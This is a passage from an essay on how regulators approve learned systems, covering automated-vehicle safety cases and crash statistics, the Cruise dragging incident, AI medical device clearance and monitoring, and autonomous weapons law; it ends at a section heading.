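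The second phrase resembles the test for dangerous driving in British criminal law, which is whether the driving falls far below what one would expect of a competent and careful driver. Jurors can apply that test without a number because they judge one past event, but a regulator has to apply it to millions of future journeys.

UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a proposed explanation of the phrase, treats the careful driver as a general comparison. A maker may model a reference driver, describe how a good driver behaves, or combine several methods, and the proposal does not treat any of these as better than the others. Two makers could therefore choose quite different drivers. If one assumes a reaction time of 0.75 seconds and the other assumes 1.5 seconds, their cars may start braking 12.5 metres apart at 60 kilometres per hour.

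An earlier UN rule, Regulation No. 157 of 2021, was more exact. It covers cars that drive themselves on motorways. According to *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, it gives two driver models for three types of event, to separate the crashes that the car must avoid from those that a good driver could not have prevented. In one model, the driver notices a danger, responds 0.75 seconds later and brakes at up to 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity. At 60 kilometres per hour, this driver needs about 31 metres to stop, plus a little more while the brakes build up pressure. If the vehicle ahead swerves away and reveals a stationary car 60 metres off, the automated car must therefore stop in time, but it does not have to avoid a collision if the gap is 20 metres.

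That approach suits a motorway, where a few types of event cover much of the danger. It suits cities less well, and the drafters could not even agree on what counts as a road user. UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) describes a proposal made in May to include animals in the definition. Some experts asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the question.

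A pass mark based on deaths would be impractical, because showing that a system matches the average American driver would take 275 million miles without a death, and no maker could drive that far before sale. A fixed set of driving tests would be practical, but developers could train their systems to pass those tests without making them safer in other situations. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, pointed out in its comments on the draft that the US government has admitted that the data and methods for performance standards "do not yet exist".

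The Alliance nevertheless wanted something more measurable. Under the draft, driving behaviour "shall not cause collisions", which the Alliance considers unachievable, and makers must consider "reasonably foreseeable" situations, with no indication of how many are enough. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, also objected that a comparison with a hypothetical driver is insufficient without objective criteria. Since both the industry and its critics find the requirements unclear, the regulators probably need to clarify them.

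### One branch of a safety case

A safety case starts with a broad claim and divides it into narrower ones until each can rest on evidence. Suppose a maker claims that its taxi will avoid people who cross a dark street away from a crossing, whenever a competent and careful driver could avoid them. The taxi's top speed is 30 miles per hour. With brakes that respond in half a second and slow the car by 5 metres per second squared, it needs about 25 metres to stop. An invented version of this branch might look like this:

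| Claim | Evidence | Counter-evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The car detects the person at least 50 metres away | Night track tests with dummies in dark clothes, in a wheelchair and pushing a bicycle | A later detection in any of these tests |
| It keeps tracking the person if the detector changes its label | Simulated crossings in which testers force the label to change | A predicted path that starts again from nothing |
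| It brakes in time | Many simulated crossings, with a sample repeated on a track | Longer stopping distances on the track than in the simulator |
| It can still stop if a camera fails | Track tests in which engineers disconnect the camera | Mud that blinds the camera and the laser scanner together |
| The other claims stay true in service | Near misses per million miles, compared with a forecast | A rise after a software update |

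The second row is there because of the collision in Tempe, where the software discarded a woman's earlier positions whenever it reclassified her. The maker has to show that the car will still stop when the detector makes a mistake, but doesn't have to know which pixels will cause the mistake.

The safety case depends mostly on the third row. By the formula for a failure-free test, 3,000 independent simulated crossings without a collision would show, with 95% confidence, that the car hits fewer than 1 person in 1,000. For a fleet that meets 100 such people a night, that rate would still allow a collision every ten nights. To support a claim of less than one collision in ten years, the maker needs about 1.1 million clean crossings. A simulator can produce them quickly, so a good reviewer would spend more time checking that simulated pedestrians look and move like real ones than reviewing the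 million results.

Someone also has to notice what the branch leaves out. The table doesn't include a person lying in the road, and the method doesn't guarantee that anyone will add that case.

### The Nimrod Review

A British safety case has already underestimated a fatal danger. On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot pipe. In a recent safety case for the aircraft, prepared for the Ministry of Defence, BAE Systems had rated this danger as tolerable.

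The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated for the government, and his report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people who wrote the safety case assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for over 30 years, so they treated the work as a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, agreed to the result without reading BAE's reports.

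Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them short and easy to understand. He wanted the people who operate the aircraft to write them instead of buying them from consultants. He also preferred the name "risk case", because an author who sets out to show that something is safe tends to look for evidence that it is.

The UN rules guard against the same result in several ways. An independent reviewer must check the safety case, auditors examine the company's procedures, and the authority assesses the argument and can test the car. Reports from the road can also prove a claim wrong after approval, which should make it harder to leave an outdated case unrevised.

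Some of these protections may be weak in practice. According to the Alliance, the draft does not specify whether the independent reviewer must come from outside the company or what qualifications they need. The Alliance wants to allow internal reviewers and argues that no country yet has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the rules envisage. Consumer Reports opposes internal review and warns that without independent evaluation a safety case could become a "documentation exercise". QinetiQ's part in the Nimrod case suggests that outside reviewers help only if they have the time, skill and authority to find fault.

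The Alliance fears that accident victims' lawyers in the United States could obtain a company's safety analyses and use them as admissions, so it wants the analyses legally protected. An engineer who expects to read "we have not tested this" aloud in court may not write it. But a protection broad enough to encourage honesty could also prevent victims from learning what the company knew.

### American, British and European approval

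American self-certification also covers a driverless car if it keeps its steering wheel and pedals and meets the ordinary safety standards. States can require permits, as California does. A company that wants to leave out the controls needs an exemption from the standards that assume a human driver. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes a more flexible exemption, closer to a licence than to a certificate for a fixed design. The agency first authorises the operations that the car can handle now and can revise the terms as its abilities change.

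NHTSA is also rewriting old standards so that a car without a driver does not need windscreen wipers or a brake pedal. In March 2026 it began work on performance requirements for the driving system. By law, these requirements must be objective and a maker must be able to check that its car meets them, so NHTSA will have to find the measurable criteria that the UN rules lack.

The United States voted for the UN rules but, according to Sidley, will almost certainly not copy them into its own regulations. Two days after the vote, NHTSA withdrew AV STEP, a voluntary programme it had proposed in January 2025. Companies would have accepted reporting duties and independent safety assessments in return for possible exemptions. According to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the agency concluded that few companies would take part.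 The National Safety Council, a charity, had wanted participation to be compulsory.

Britain chose to require approval before driverless cars can be used. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must write safety principles that aim for these cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make the roads safer. A company, the *authorised self-driving entity*, is responsible for how an approved car drives, and the person in the driver's seat cannot be prosecuted for most driving offences while the system is in control. The Act also makes it a crime for the company to withhold safety information or give false information about safety. In 2025 the government planned to bring the full regulatory system into effect in the second half of 2027.

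The EU has approved fully automated vehicles since 2022 under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). The regulation suggests an indicative rate of one death per 10 million hours of operation, but a maker may use a different measure if it can justify it. To support that rate with 95% confidence, a maker would need about 30 million hours without a death. The EU has limited each vehicle type to 1,500 new registrations a year, and 1,500 cars driving day and night would take more than two years to accumulate those hours.

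*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifts the limit only for cars that park themselves. They may travel at no more than 30 kilometres per hour and must avoid every collision with anyone or anything in their path. Testers place an object behind a curve, at the top and bottom of a ramp and in the middle of a parking space. The object is the size of the smallest road user that the car can detect. The authority sets the pass and fail criteria. Regulators can evidently set a pass mark when a car is slow, its surroundings are simple and stopping is nearly always safe.

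### What the crash figures show

NHTSA received reports of 517 crashes involving automated driving systems between June and December 2025. That count is a poor measure of safety, because companies do not have to report how far their cars drove. Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to collect the mileage too.

The most detailed comparisons come from Waymo, a sister company of Google that runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Kusano and colleagues, most of them Waymo employees, published one in 2025 that covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January of that year. They compared Waymo's crashes with police records for human drivers in the same cities and on similar types of road. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes with injuries, with airbag deployments and with serious injuries. For collisions with other vehicles at junctions, the results were:

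| Type of junction crash | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 96% | 87% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed | 91% | 76% to 98% |

The researchers divided the crashes into 11 types and found no type in which Waymo was significantly worse. Injuries to pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists all fell. These reductions are too large to be due to chance, and only a very serious error in the comparison could account for them.

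The results still call for caution because Waymo supplied the mileage and employs most of the researchers. People don't report every minor injury to the police, so the human figures depend on an estimate of unreported injuries. Waymo also chooses where it operates and can suspend service in bad weather, while human drivers may have to travel through it.

Liability claims provide evidence that doesn't depend on police reports. A 2024 study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re covered 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's vehicles. Human drivers would have caused about 26 injury claims over that distance, and Waymo had two. People outside the company file the claims, so Waymo can't reduce the number by classifying its crashes generously. But Waymo's staff helped write this study too.

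None of these results can yet show that the cars cause fewer deaths. Waymo had driven 127 million driverless miles by September 2025. Average American traffic, at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, would produce about 1.4 deaths over that distance. Even with no deaths, the formula would rule out only rates above about 2.4 per 100 million miles, more than twice the human rate. People have died in crashes involving Waymo's cars. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of vehicles at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. It seems unfair to blame the Waymo, but an analyst who excludes such deaths must also exclude equivalent deaths from the human figures.

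The benchmark also depends on which human drivers are counted. Drunk drivers are involved in about 30% of American road deaths but drive few of the miles. Without those deaths, the benchmark falls to about 0.76 per 100 million miles, and a company would need about 390 million miles without a death to show that its vehicles match it. This lower benchmark is closer to the competent and careful driver described in the UN rules. The fleet has grown since 2025 and will eventually cover such distances, though not with a single version of the software.

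### Better on average

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in automated-car safety, argues that a lower average rate of harm would not be enough. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 100 people a year, including 20 pedestrians, and the driverless cars that replace them kill 60, including 40 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall by 40%, but pedestrian deaths would double, and pedestrians don't get the benefit of riding in the cars. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Koopman and the lawyer William Widen argue that the definition of safety should include legal and ethical limits, such as limits on shifting risk onto pedestrians, as well as overall risk.

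Koopman also objects to excusing reckless behaviour because of a good record. A human driver who runs a red light cannot avoid a penalty by pointing to 20 years without an accident. *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (Koopman, 2023), given to Congress, recommends that companies follow their own industry's safety standards and calls this the only viable way to achieve safety.

The usual reply is that people also die while approval is delayed. In the invented city, if a regulator insists on fixing the danger to pedestrians first, 40 more people die each year until it is fixed. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND argued in *The Enemy of Good* (2017) that allowing cars only slightly safer than human drivers could save many more lives over the decades than waiting for nearly perfect ones. Waymo's supporters can add that its figures show no transfer of risk to pedestrians.

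That last point addresses the worry about pedestrians for Waymo's fleet, as far as the data goes, but it does not cover harms that human drivers rarely cause and that crash statistics may miss. In July 2026 NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers about a pattern of driverless cars entering emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and failing to respond to flares, smoke or traffic cones. If a patient died in a delayed ambulance, collision comparisons would not count the death. In its letter, the agency praised the technology's potential to reduce deaths but called this behaviour a "functional insufficiency" and refused to treat emergency scenes as rare exceptions.

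Many failures can also happen at once. DiFeliciantonio (2026) reports in *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* that the city's residents have complained about malfunctions during a power cut and traffic jams on 4 July. A power cut confuses human drivers too, but vehicles that run the same software can all respond to it with the same mistake.

Koopman's argument supports adding conditions to an approval much more strongly than it supports refusing one. Regulators already take this approach with ordinary cars. NHTSA can seek a recall for a dangerous defect even in a model that is safer than average, and its letter applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. The harder case is a defect that nobody can repair quickly in a fleet that is saving lives. The regulator would then have to choose between protecting the people the defect endangers and protecting those who would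 be killed if the fleet were withdrawn.

### Cruise

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but still hit her, then stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the car pulled towards the kerb, as it would after a minor collision, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. California had let Cruise expand its paid driverless service across the city less than two months earlier.

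Cruise staff met state and federal officials the next day. They knew about the dragging but did not mention it, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate. They had planned to let a video show what happened, but a poor internet connection interrupted it in some meetings. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports to NHTSA.

On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision. In 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million, and later admitted in a criminal case that it had submitted a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

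The software fault was serious, but the recall corrected it within weeks, while the damage to trust lasted longer. A regulator that accepts that a learned system will fail in ways nobody predicted relies on the company to report each new failure honestly. Once the company conceals one, the regulator has reason to doubt even the true parts of the safety case.

The draft UN rules would have helped in some respects. They require a car to stay where it is after a collision unless somebody directing traffic tells it to move, which would have ruled out the manoeuvre that dragged the pedestrian. An authority could also check the company's account against the car's recorder, though it would still need people who know which data to request.

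Governments have not yet settled exactly what manufacturers must report. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposes that a performance problem should count as an unreasonable risk only after an analysis of its frequency and severity. That is sensible for small faults, but it could give a company a reason to wait after a first severe one. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a related proposal, notes that the rules do not require a report when a car reaches its mitigated risk condition but stops in an unsafe place. A taxi that stops in front of an ambulance might therefore count as having stopped successfully. According to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the forum may adopt guidance on such questions in March 2027, about two months after Regulation No. 185 is due to take effect.

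## Medical devices: approval on measured benefit

Drug regulators often approve medicines that nobody can fully explain. Since 1962, American law has required a drug's maker to show in well-controlled studies that the drug works, but not to explain how. In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients by chance to the new drug or a comparison. The two groups are then alike on average, so if many more patients recover on the new drug, the drug is the likely reason. A regulator can accept that result without knowing what the drug does inside the body, which makes medicine the main counterexample to the idea that regulators have to understand what they approve.

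### Clozapine

Doctors prescribe clozapine for schizophrenia when other drugs have failed. Its American label describes the mechanism as unknown. In some patients the drug wipes out the white blood cells that fight infection, which can be fatal. Eight patients in Finland died this way in 1975, and the manufacturer withdrew clozapine from several countries.

A trial that John Kane and colleagues published in 1988 brought clozapine back. They studied 268 patients whom other drugs had not helped. After six weeks, 30% of those on clozapine had improved substantially, compared with 4% of those on an older drug. The FDA approved clozapine for such patients the following year, and each had to have a weekly blood test before receiving more tablets.

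The benefit for every 1,000 patients, compared with the older drug, was roughly:

1,000 × (0.30 − 0.04) = 260 more patients who improve

The early label put the chance of the blood disorder at 1.3% in the first year. About 32% of the cases then known worldwide had been fatal, mostly before doctors knew to watch for the disorder. Without early warning, the cost would be roughly:

1,000 × 0.013 × 0.32 ≈ 4 deaths

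The death rate was far lower with weekly blood tests. Of the 99,502 Americans who took clozapine between 1990 and 1994, 382 developed the disorder and 12 died of it, or about 0.12 deaths per 1,000 patients. The drug would thus help about 60 extra patients for each one it killed without blood tests, and more than 2,000 with them.

These figures leave out clozapine's other dangers, such as inflammation of the heart, and a six-week trial can't show how patients fare over ten years. There is no formula for how many improved lives justify one death, so the FDA had to use its judgment. The case for approval was stronger because the patients were very ill and had nothing else to try. The same death rate would probably rule out a drug for mild insomnia.

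The FDA could forecast fairly well how many patients taking clozapine would improve and how many would die, though nobody could say which ones. The drug became acceptable partly because of this aggregate predictability and partly because doctors knew one of its failure modes. The patient's white blood cells disappear, usually in the first months of treatment, and a cheap test reveals the loss in time. In 2025 the FDA stopped requiring pharmacists to see the test results, though it still advises doctors to do the tests.

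Trials are also poor at finding rare harms. If none of 3,000 patients dies, the formula for failure-free tests rules out only death rates above about 1 in 1,000, so regulators keep collecting reports of harm after approval. They can usually assume that next year's tablets will contain the same molecule as those in the trial.

### Approval by resemblance

Medical devices seldom go through trials as large as those for drugs. American law sorts devices into three classes. Class I covers simple products such as bandages, and most of them need no review. Class III devices, such as heart valves, need premarket approval.

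Most devices that the FDA reviews are in Class II, and their makers usually seek *clearance*. To get it, a maker must show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already lawfully on sale, called the *predicate*. Both must have the same intended use, and any new technology must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. If a low- or moderate-risk device has no predicate, the maker can ask the FDA to classify it as a new type. Once classified, the device can serve as a predicate for others.

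Clearance spares makers from repeating trials for every new model of syringe. But small differences between each device and the one before it can add up to a large one. In 2010 DePuy recalled an all-metal artificial hip that the FDA had cleared because it resembled earlier devices. British records had shown that about one patient in eight needed another operation within five years. In 2013 Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced the chain of comparisons behind the clearance and found 95 earlier devices going back more than five decades.

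Makers also keep a file of hazards. The international standard, ISO 14971, requires them to list a device's hazards, describe how each could injure someone, estimate the probability and severity, reduce the risk, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable given the benefits. They must update the file with experience from use. The standard sets no acceptable level of risk, so the maker has to propose one and defend it.

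An invented example shows what the file must cover for a learned device. Suppose a program reads head scans and moves any that seem to show bleeding to the top of the radiologist's queue. A hospital takes 10,000 scans, of which 500 show bleeding, and the program misses 8% of those, or 40. If 1 patient in 100 with a bleed dies from waiting in the ordinary queue, the hospital can expect:

- 5 deaths without the program, because all 500 patients wait
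- 0.4 deaths with it, because only 40 do

The program appears to save between four and five lives. But if radiologists come to trust it and leave unflagged scans until the next morning, the risk of death from waiting might rise to 1 in 8. Five of the 40 missed patients would then die, cancelling the benefit even though the program's accuracy had not changed. A file that lists only the program's errors would omit this risk, much as the Therac-25's fault tree omitted programming errors.

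### The evidence behind cleared AI devices

Researchers can test a learned device the way they test drugs. In Sweden, the MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each X-ray, or to screening in which a learned program decided which X-rays needed a second reader. Radiologists using the program found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group, and did 44% fewer readings. Results published in 2026 addressed the worry that the program might miss dangerous tumours. Cancers found between screenings were slightly rarer with the program, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76. The difference could be chance, but the result is good evidence that the program did no harm, and nobody had to explain which patterns in the X-rays it used.

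Few AI devices have such evidence. The FDA's public list had about 1,250 of them by July 2025, and the agency had let most onto the market by clearance. Four reviews give an idea of what their makers had shown:

| Review | Devices | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, 2021 | 130 | For 126, only tests on data that hospitals had already collected |
| Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues, 2024 | 521 | No published clinical validation for 226, randomised trials for 22 |
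| Lin and colleagues, 2025 | 691 | Fewer than 1% reported results for patients' health |
| Lee and colleagues, 2025 | 950 | 182 recalls, affecting 60 devices |

A test on old scans can show that a program agrees with experts, but not whether doctors act on the output or whether patients live longer. Such a test is enough for some devices. A program that measures the volume of a heart, for example, can be useful if its measurements are right. The case for trials is stronger when a program changes who gets treated first.

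The recall figures are harder to interpret, partly because a recall may mean anything from a small software correction to a dangerous misdiagnosis. About 6% of the devices in Lee's review were recalled. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and devices without clinical validation had more recalls. This is consistent with makers finding problems in hospitals that they could have found beforehand, but riskier kinds of device may also be harder to validate.

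### Changing a model after approval

Most AI devices use frozen models. The maker may later want to retrain the model, for example because hospitals have bought new scanners, but a significant change normally requires a new submission to the FDA. This requirement discourages makers from fixing a model that is getting worse.

Congress created a way round this in 2022, called a *predetermined change control plan*. The maker describes future changes in its original application, and if the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can carry them out without another review. Under the FDA's guidance, the plan has three parts. For the program that looks for bleeding, they might contain:

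| Part of the plan | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Planned changes | Retrain the model on images from two new makes of scanner |
| Method for making and checking them | Test on 1,000 new scans with bleeding, from hospitals that supplied no training data; release only if the model finds at least 92% overall and on each make |
| Assessment of their impact | More false alarms could delay other patients; restore the old version if alarms rise by a fifth |

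The maker couldn't use this plan to make the device detect tumours, because the device has to keep its intended use. If a change fell outside the plan, or a retrained model failed the test, the maker would have to keep the old version or go back to the FDA.

If the plan only required each version to be no more than one percentage point worse than the last, ten permitted updates could reduce the share of bleeds found from 92% to 82%. Comparing every version with the one the FDA reviewed is safer. The test scans must also be new each time.

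The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software covers the rest of the application. It recommends that makers describe their training and test data, report accuracy for different patient groups, explain how people will use the output and, where appropriate, plan how to monitor the device after sale.

Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has been trying out similar plans in its AI Airlock, a programme in which companies and the regulator test new approaches together. British device regulations do not yet formally provide for such plans. MHRA's *AI Airlock Post Market Surveillance and PCCPs Simulation Report* notes that it is difficult to decide which changes are significant, because the effect of retraining may become clear only after hospitals have used the new version for some time. MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report* concludes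 that, for the original approval too, controlled tests don't sufficiently reproduce how a device performs in real use.

### Learner plates for new models

The MHRA set up a National Commission in September 2025 to advise on these problems. The commission, led by two practising doctors, Alastair Denniston and Henrietta Hughes, gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people and published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) summarises them.

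In Britain, makers of low-risk devices currently declare their own compliance, while approved bodies assess riskier devices (Quarterly Medical Law Review, *National Commission calls for evidence on the regulation of AI in healthcare*, 2026). The National Commission found that many AI products enter the market through self-declaration, so regulators know little about their risks and benefits. It wants a new classification that would subject some of these products to more scrutiny before use.

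Its best-known proposal is *staged authorisation*, which it compares to a learner driver's L-plates. Hospitals would first use a new model under close supervision and tight restrictions. The maker would get fuller authorisation once the model had proved safe and effective there. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, these early hospitals would have to show that they were ready to manage the model.

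The Commission also wants monitoring to continue for as long as a device is in use. Since June 2025, British manufacturers have had to keep a monitoring plan and to investigate and report serious problems. The new recommendations would add more regular performance reports and a procedure for reporting when performance declines. They would also improve the Yellow Card scheme, through which doctors and patients report side effects and faulty devices. Contracts would divide these duties between manufacturer and hospital so that frontline staff didn't carry them all. The public could look up the safety record of a particular device.

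The regulator's grounds for withdrawing a model are less clear. The Commission wants stronger enforcement powers, including fines, for when a product falls short of the standards patients expect. The MHRA announcement gives no error rate at which a hospital would have to switch a device off.

A workable limit depends on how many cases the monitor can count. Suppose a stroke detector missed 5% of strokes when the MHRA authorised it, and the agency wants to know if that rate has doubled. It could order a review whenever the detector misses 10 or more of the last 100 confirmed strokes. A detector that still missed 5% would trigger a review about 3% of the time, but one that missed 10% would fail to trigger a review almost half the time. With 400 strokes and a limit of 30 misses, the false-alarm rate would be about 2%, and the worse detector would trigger a review about 96% of the time. A hospital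 that sees one stroke a day would need over a year to count 400, while 20 such hospitals pooling their figures would need three weeks. The Commission's proposals for sharing information may therefore matter more than the power to impose fines.

The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, according to MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026), but it has so far committed only to exploring staged authorisation. Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) gives the timetable: draft guidance on changes to devices by the end of December, a consultation on classification in 2027, and a full schedule by spring 2027. The third phase of the AI Airlock will test ways of monitoring devices in use, according to Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations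 in full* (2026).

### Generative models

These methods work best when a device answers one question. The program that looks for bleeding outputs yes or no for each scan, which testers can compare with the correct answer. A generative model produces text, images or sound, and has unlimited possible outputs. It may give two patients with the same complaint different advice, each partly right. Testers need a doctor to mark every answer, and doctors disagree about which answers are right.

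Device law depends on a product's intended use, but this is also hard to define. A company may sell a language model to write up consultations, and a doctor may then ask it for a diagnosis. MHRA's *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* examines such a case, TORTUS, a program that transcribes consultations and extracts clinically relevant information. Its maker has declared it a Class I device. Under separate MHRA guidance, products intended only to transcribe, summarise or draft letters for a clinician to review are not medical devices. But a summary that omits a patient's chest pain could be as dangerous as a wrong diagnosis, particularly if the next doctor reads only the summary.

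Many makers also build their products on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that another company trained and may update. An update could change how a device behaves even if its maker has changed nothing.

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative devices. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) notes that the agency is seeking opinions on 26 questions and that the paper is not guidance. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026), the agency would consider a device riskier the more strongly it pushes its user towards an action, or acts by itself, and the more harm a wrong output would cause. A program that suggests three articles for a doctor to read would rank low on both counts, and one that changes insulin doses without approval would rank high.

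The FDA suggests assessing a model's *competency* before approval, an idea it borrows from the training of doctors. The model would first take benchmark tests without patients, and a clinical study would then confirm the results, according to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). After release, the manufacturer might have to monitor the foundation model as well as its own product. A foundation model's developer could also file technical information with the FDA for device makers to rely on. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), that file would not authorise any medical use. Each device maker would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective.

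The comparison with doctors has the same weakness as a driving test for a neural network, because a language model that explains heart failure well may still misread a drug label. The clinical stage is therefore the more valuable half of the proposal, but it would have to include the unplanned questions that doctors and patients ask. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work.

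The FDA received more than 500 comments, which RAPS's *GenAI* describes as competing advice. The day after the deadline, 20 October, American and British regulators discussed frameworks better suited to generative products at an industry conference in Boston, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*. Jessica Paulsen, the MHRA's deputy director for AI and software, said before the meeting that Britain was "moving from policy into practice" and wanted to work closely with the FDA, as *UK Regulator MHRA Takes AI and MedTech Agenda to AdvaMed 2026* (2026) reports. The American position is more tentative. A US health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA wanted to understand the particular challenges of generative devices and inform future guidance, and neither country has yet said how many wrong answers it would tolerate.

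### The first patients

The argument for early, provisional approval is that delay also leads to deaths. If the program that looks for bleeding saves 4.6 lives per 10,000 scans, then for a health service that takes a million scans a year, each year of delay means 460 preventable deaths. More controlled tests may not resolve the doubt, since they don't reproduce real use well.

Staging also limits the damage if the program turns out to be dangerous. Suppose a new model seriously harms 1 patient in 100 and nobody knows it. Used on 100,000 patients, the model would harm about 1,000. In a first stage of 300 patients, it would harm about three, with a 95% chance of at least one case that could serve as a warning. For a model that harms 1 patient in 1,000, the first stage would need about 3,000 patients to give the same chance.

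Those first patients still take a risk for the benefit of later ones. Doctors have always asked some people to do this, but a drug trial normally requires their consent, has a comparison group and ends on a set date. A patient who arrives unconscious in an emergency department can't agree to let a learner model read the scan. The Commission wants patients to know when AI is part of their care, but knowing doesn't allow them to refuse it. Hospitals could at least adopt a model in random order, so that those still waiting for it serve as a comparison group. Without one, nobody will know whether patients would have done better without the model.

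Provisional approvals can also be hard to end. In 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, on condition that the maker ran a further trial. That trial found no benefit in 2019, but the maker contested withdrawal, and the drug stayed on the market until 2023. Hospitals that have reorganised their work and cut staff because of a program may resist its withdrawal even more strongly.

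Supervision by doctors protects patients less than it seems to. *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (ai@cam, University of Cambridge, 2026) warns that a person can remain nominally responsible for a decision that a system has, in practice, already made.

Incident reporting is the weakest part of the scheme. Lin and colleagues found 489 reports of adverse events for 691 American AI devices, including 30 injuries and one death. The numbers may be low because the devices are safe, but doctors can't report a missed finding they don't notice. The scan looks normal, and if the patient gets worse, the disease seems to be the cause. In 2021 Wong and colleagues checked a sepsis alarm that hundreds of American hospitals were using without FDA review. At one Michigan hospital it had missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, and the hospitals' ordinary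 reporting had not revealed this.

Manufacturers don't currently fill the gap. MHRA's *AI Airlock PMS Simulation Report* describes their monitoring as mostly limited and reactive to incidents. It also covers a trial in two NHS hospitals of a dashboard from Newton's Tree, a company that sells such monitoring. The dashboard flags unusual input data, which can warn of distribution shift even when nobody knows the right diagnosis, but it can't count missed strokes, because that requires somebody to go back to the patients. Harvey (2026) argues in *Sharp focus* that provisional approval will benefit patients only if regulators enforce the monitoring and somebody pays for it.

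Regulators should therefore consider how soon a device's errors come to light when deciding how early to approve it. A missed stroke usually becomes obvious within days, so a hospital could check every case and stop using the software after a bad month. A cancer missed by screening software may not appear for two years, by which time the software could have read the X-rays of a whole country. Provisional approval is much easier to defend for the stroke software than for the screening software, which should first have evidence from something like the Swedish trial.

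## Weapons: approval where killing is the purpose

A missile that kills the soldiers its crew aimed at has worked as intended, so deaths alone don't count against a weapon as they do against a drug or a car. Predictability still matters, because the law of armed conflict restricts whom an attacker may kill, and commanders can obey it only if they can predict what the weapon will do.

Before a weapon explodes, attackers must distinguish combatants and military targets from civilians and their property. They must also take feasible precautions to reduce harm to civilians, and call off the attack if the expected harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate.

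An autonomous weapon makes it harder to judge whether an attack would be lawful. Once a person has switched it on, it selects and attacks targets by itself, usually by comparing sensor readings with a stored profile, such as the radar signature of a tank. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of armed conflict, states in its position paper *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law* (2026) that the user cannot know exactly what the weapon will strike, or when and where. A commander therefore has to judge beforehand whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, over the whole area and for as long as it stays active.

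Suppose a weapon finds 95% of the tanks in its area and mistakes 1 civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a tank. In a desert with 20 tanks and no civilians, it will attack about 19 tanks. On the edge of a city with 20 tanks and 10,000 civilian vehicles, it will attack about 19 tanks and 10 civilian vehicles. The weapon is equally accurate in both places, but the second attack may be illegal.

Whether a target is lawful can also change over time. A commander may lawfully attack a civilian bus while it is carrying troops, but an hour later it may be carrying civilians again. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) used this example to argue that autonomous weapons should attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. Armed forces already use autonomous weapons mostly in this way, often with a human supervisor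 and in places without civilians. Landmines, which are simple autonomous weapons, are the main exception.

Customary law prohibits a weapon everywhere if it cannot be directed at a specific military target, or if its effects cannot be limited as the law requires. The ICRC argues that this prohibition covers any autonomous weapon whose output the user cannot understand, predict or explain, and compares using one to "blind firing".

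### The review under Article 36

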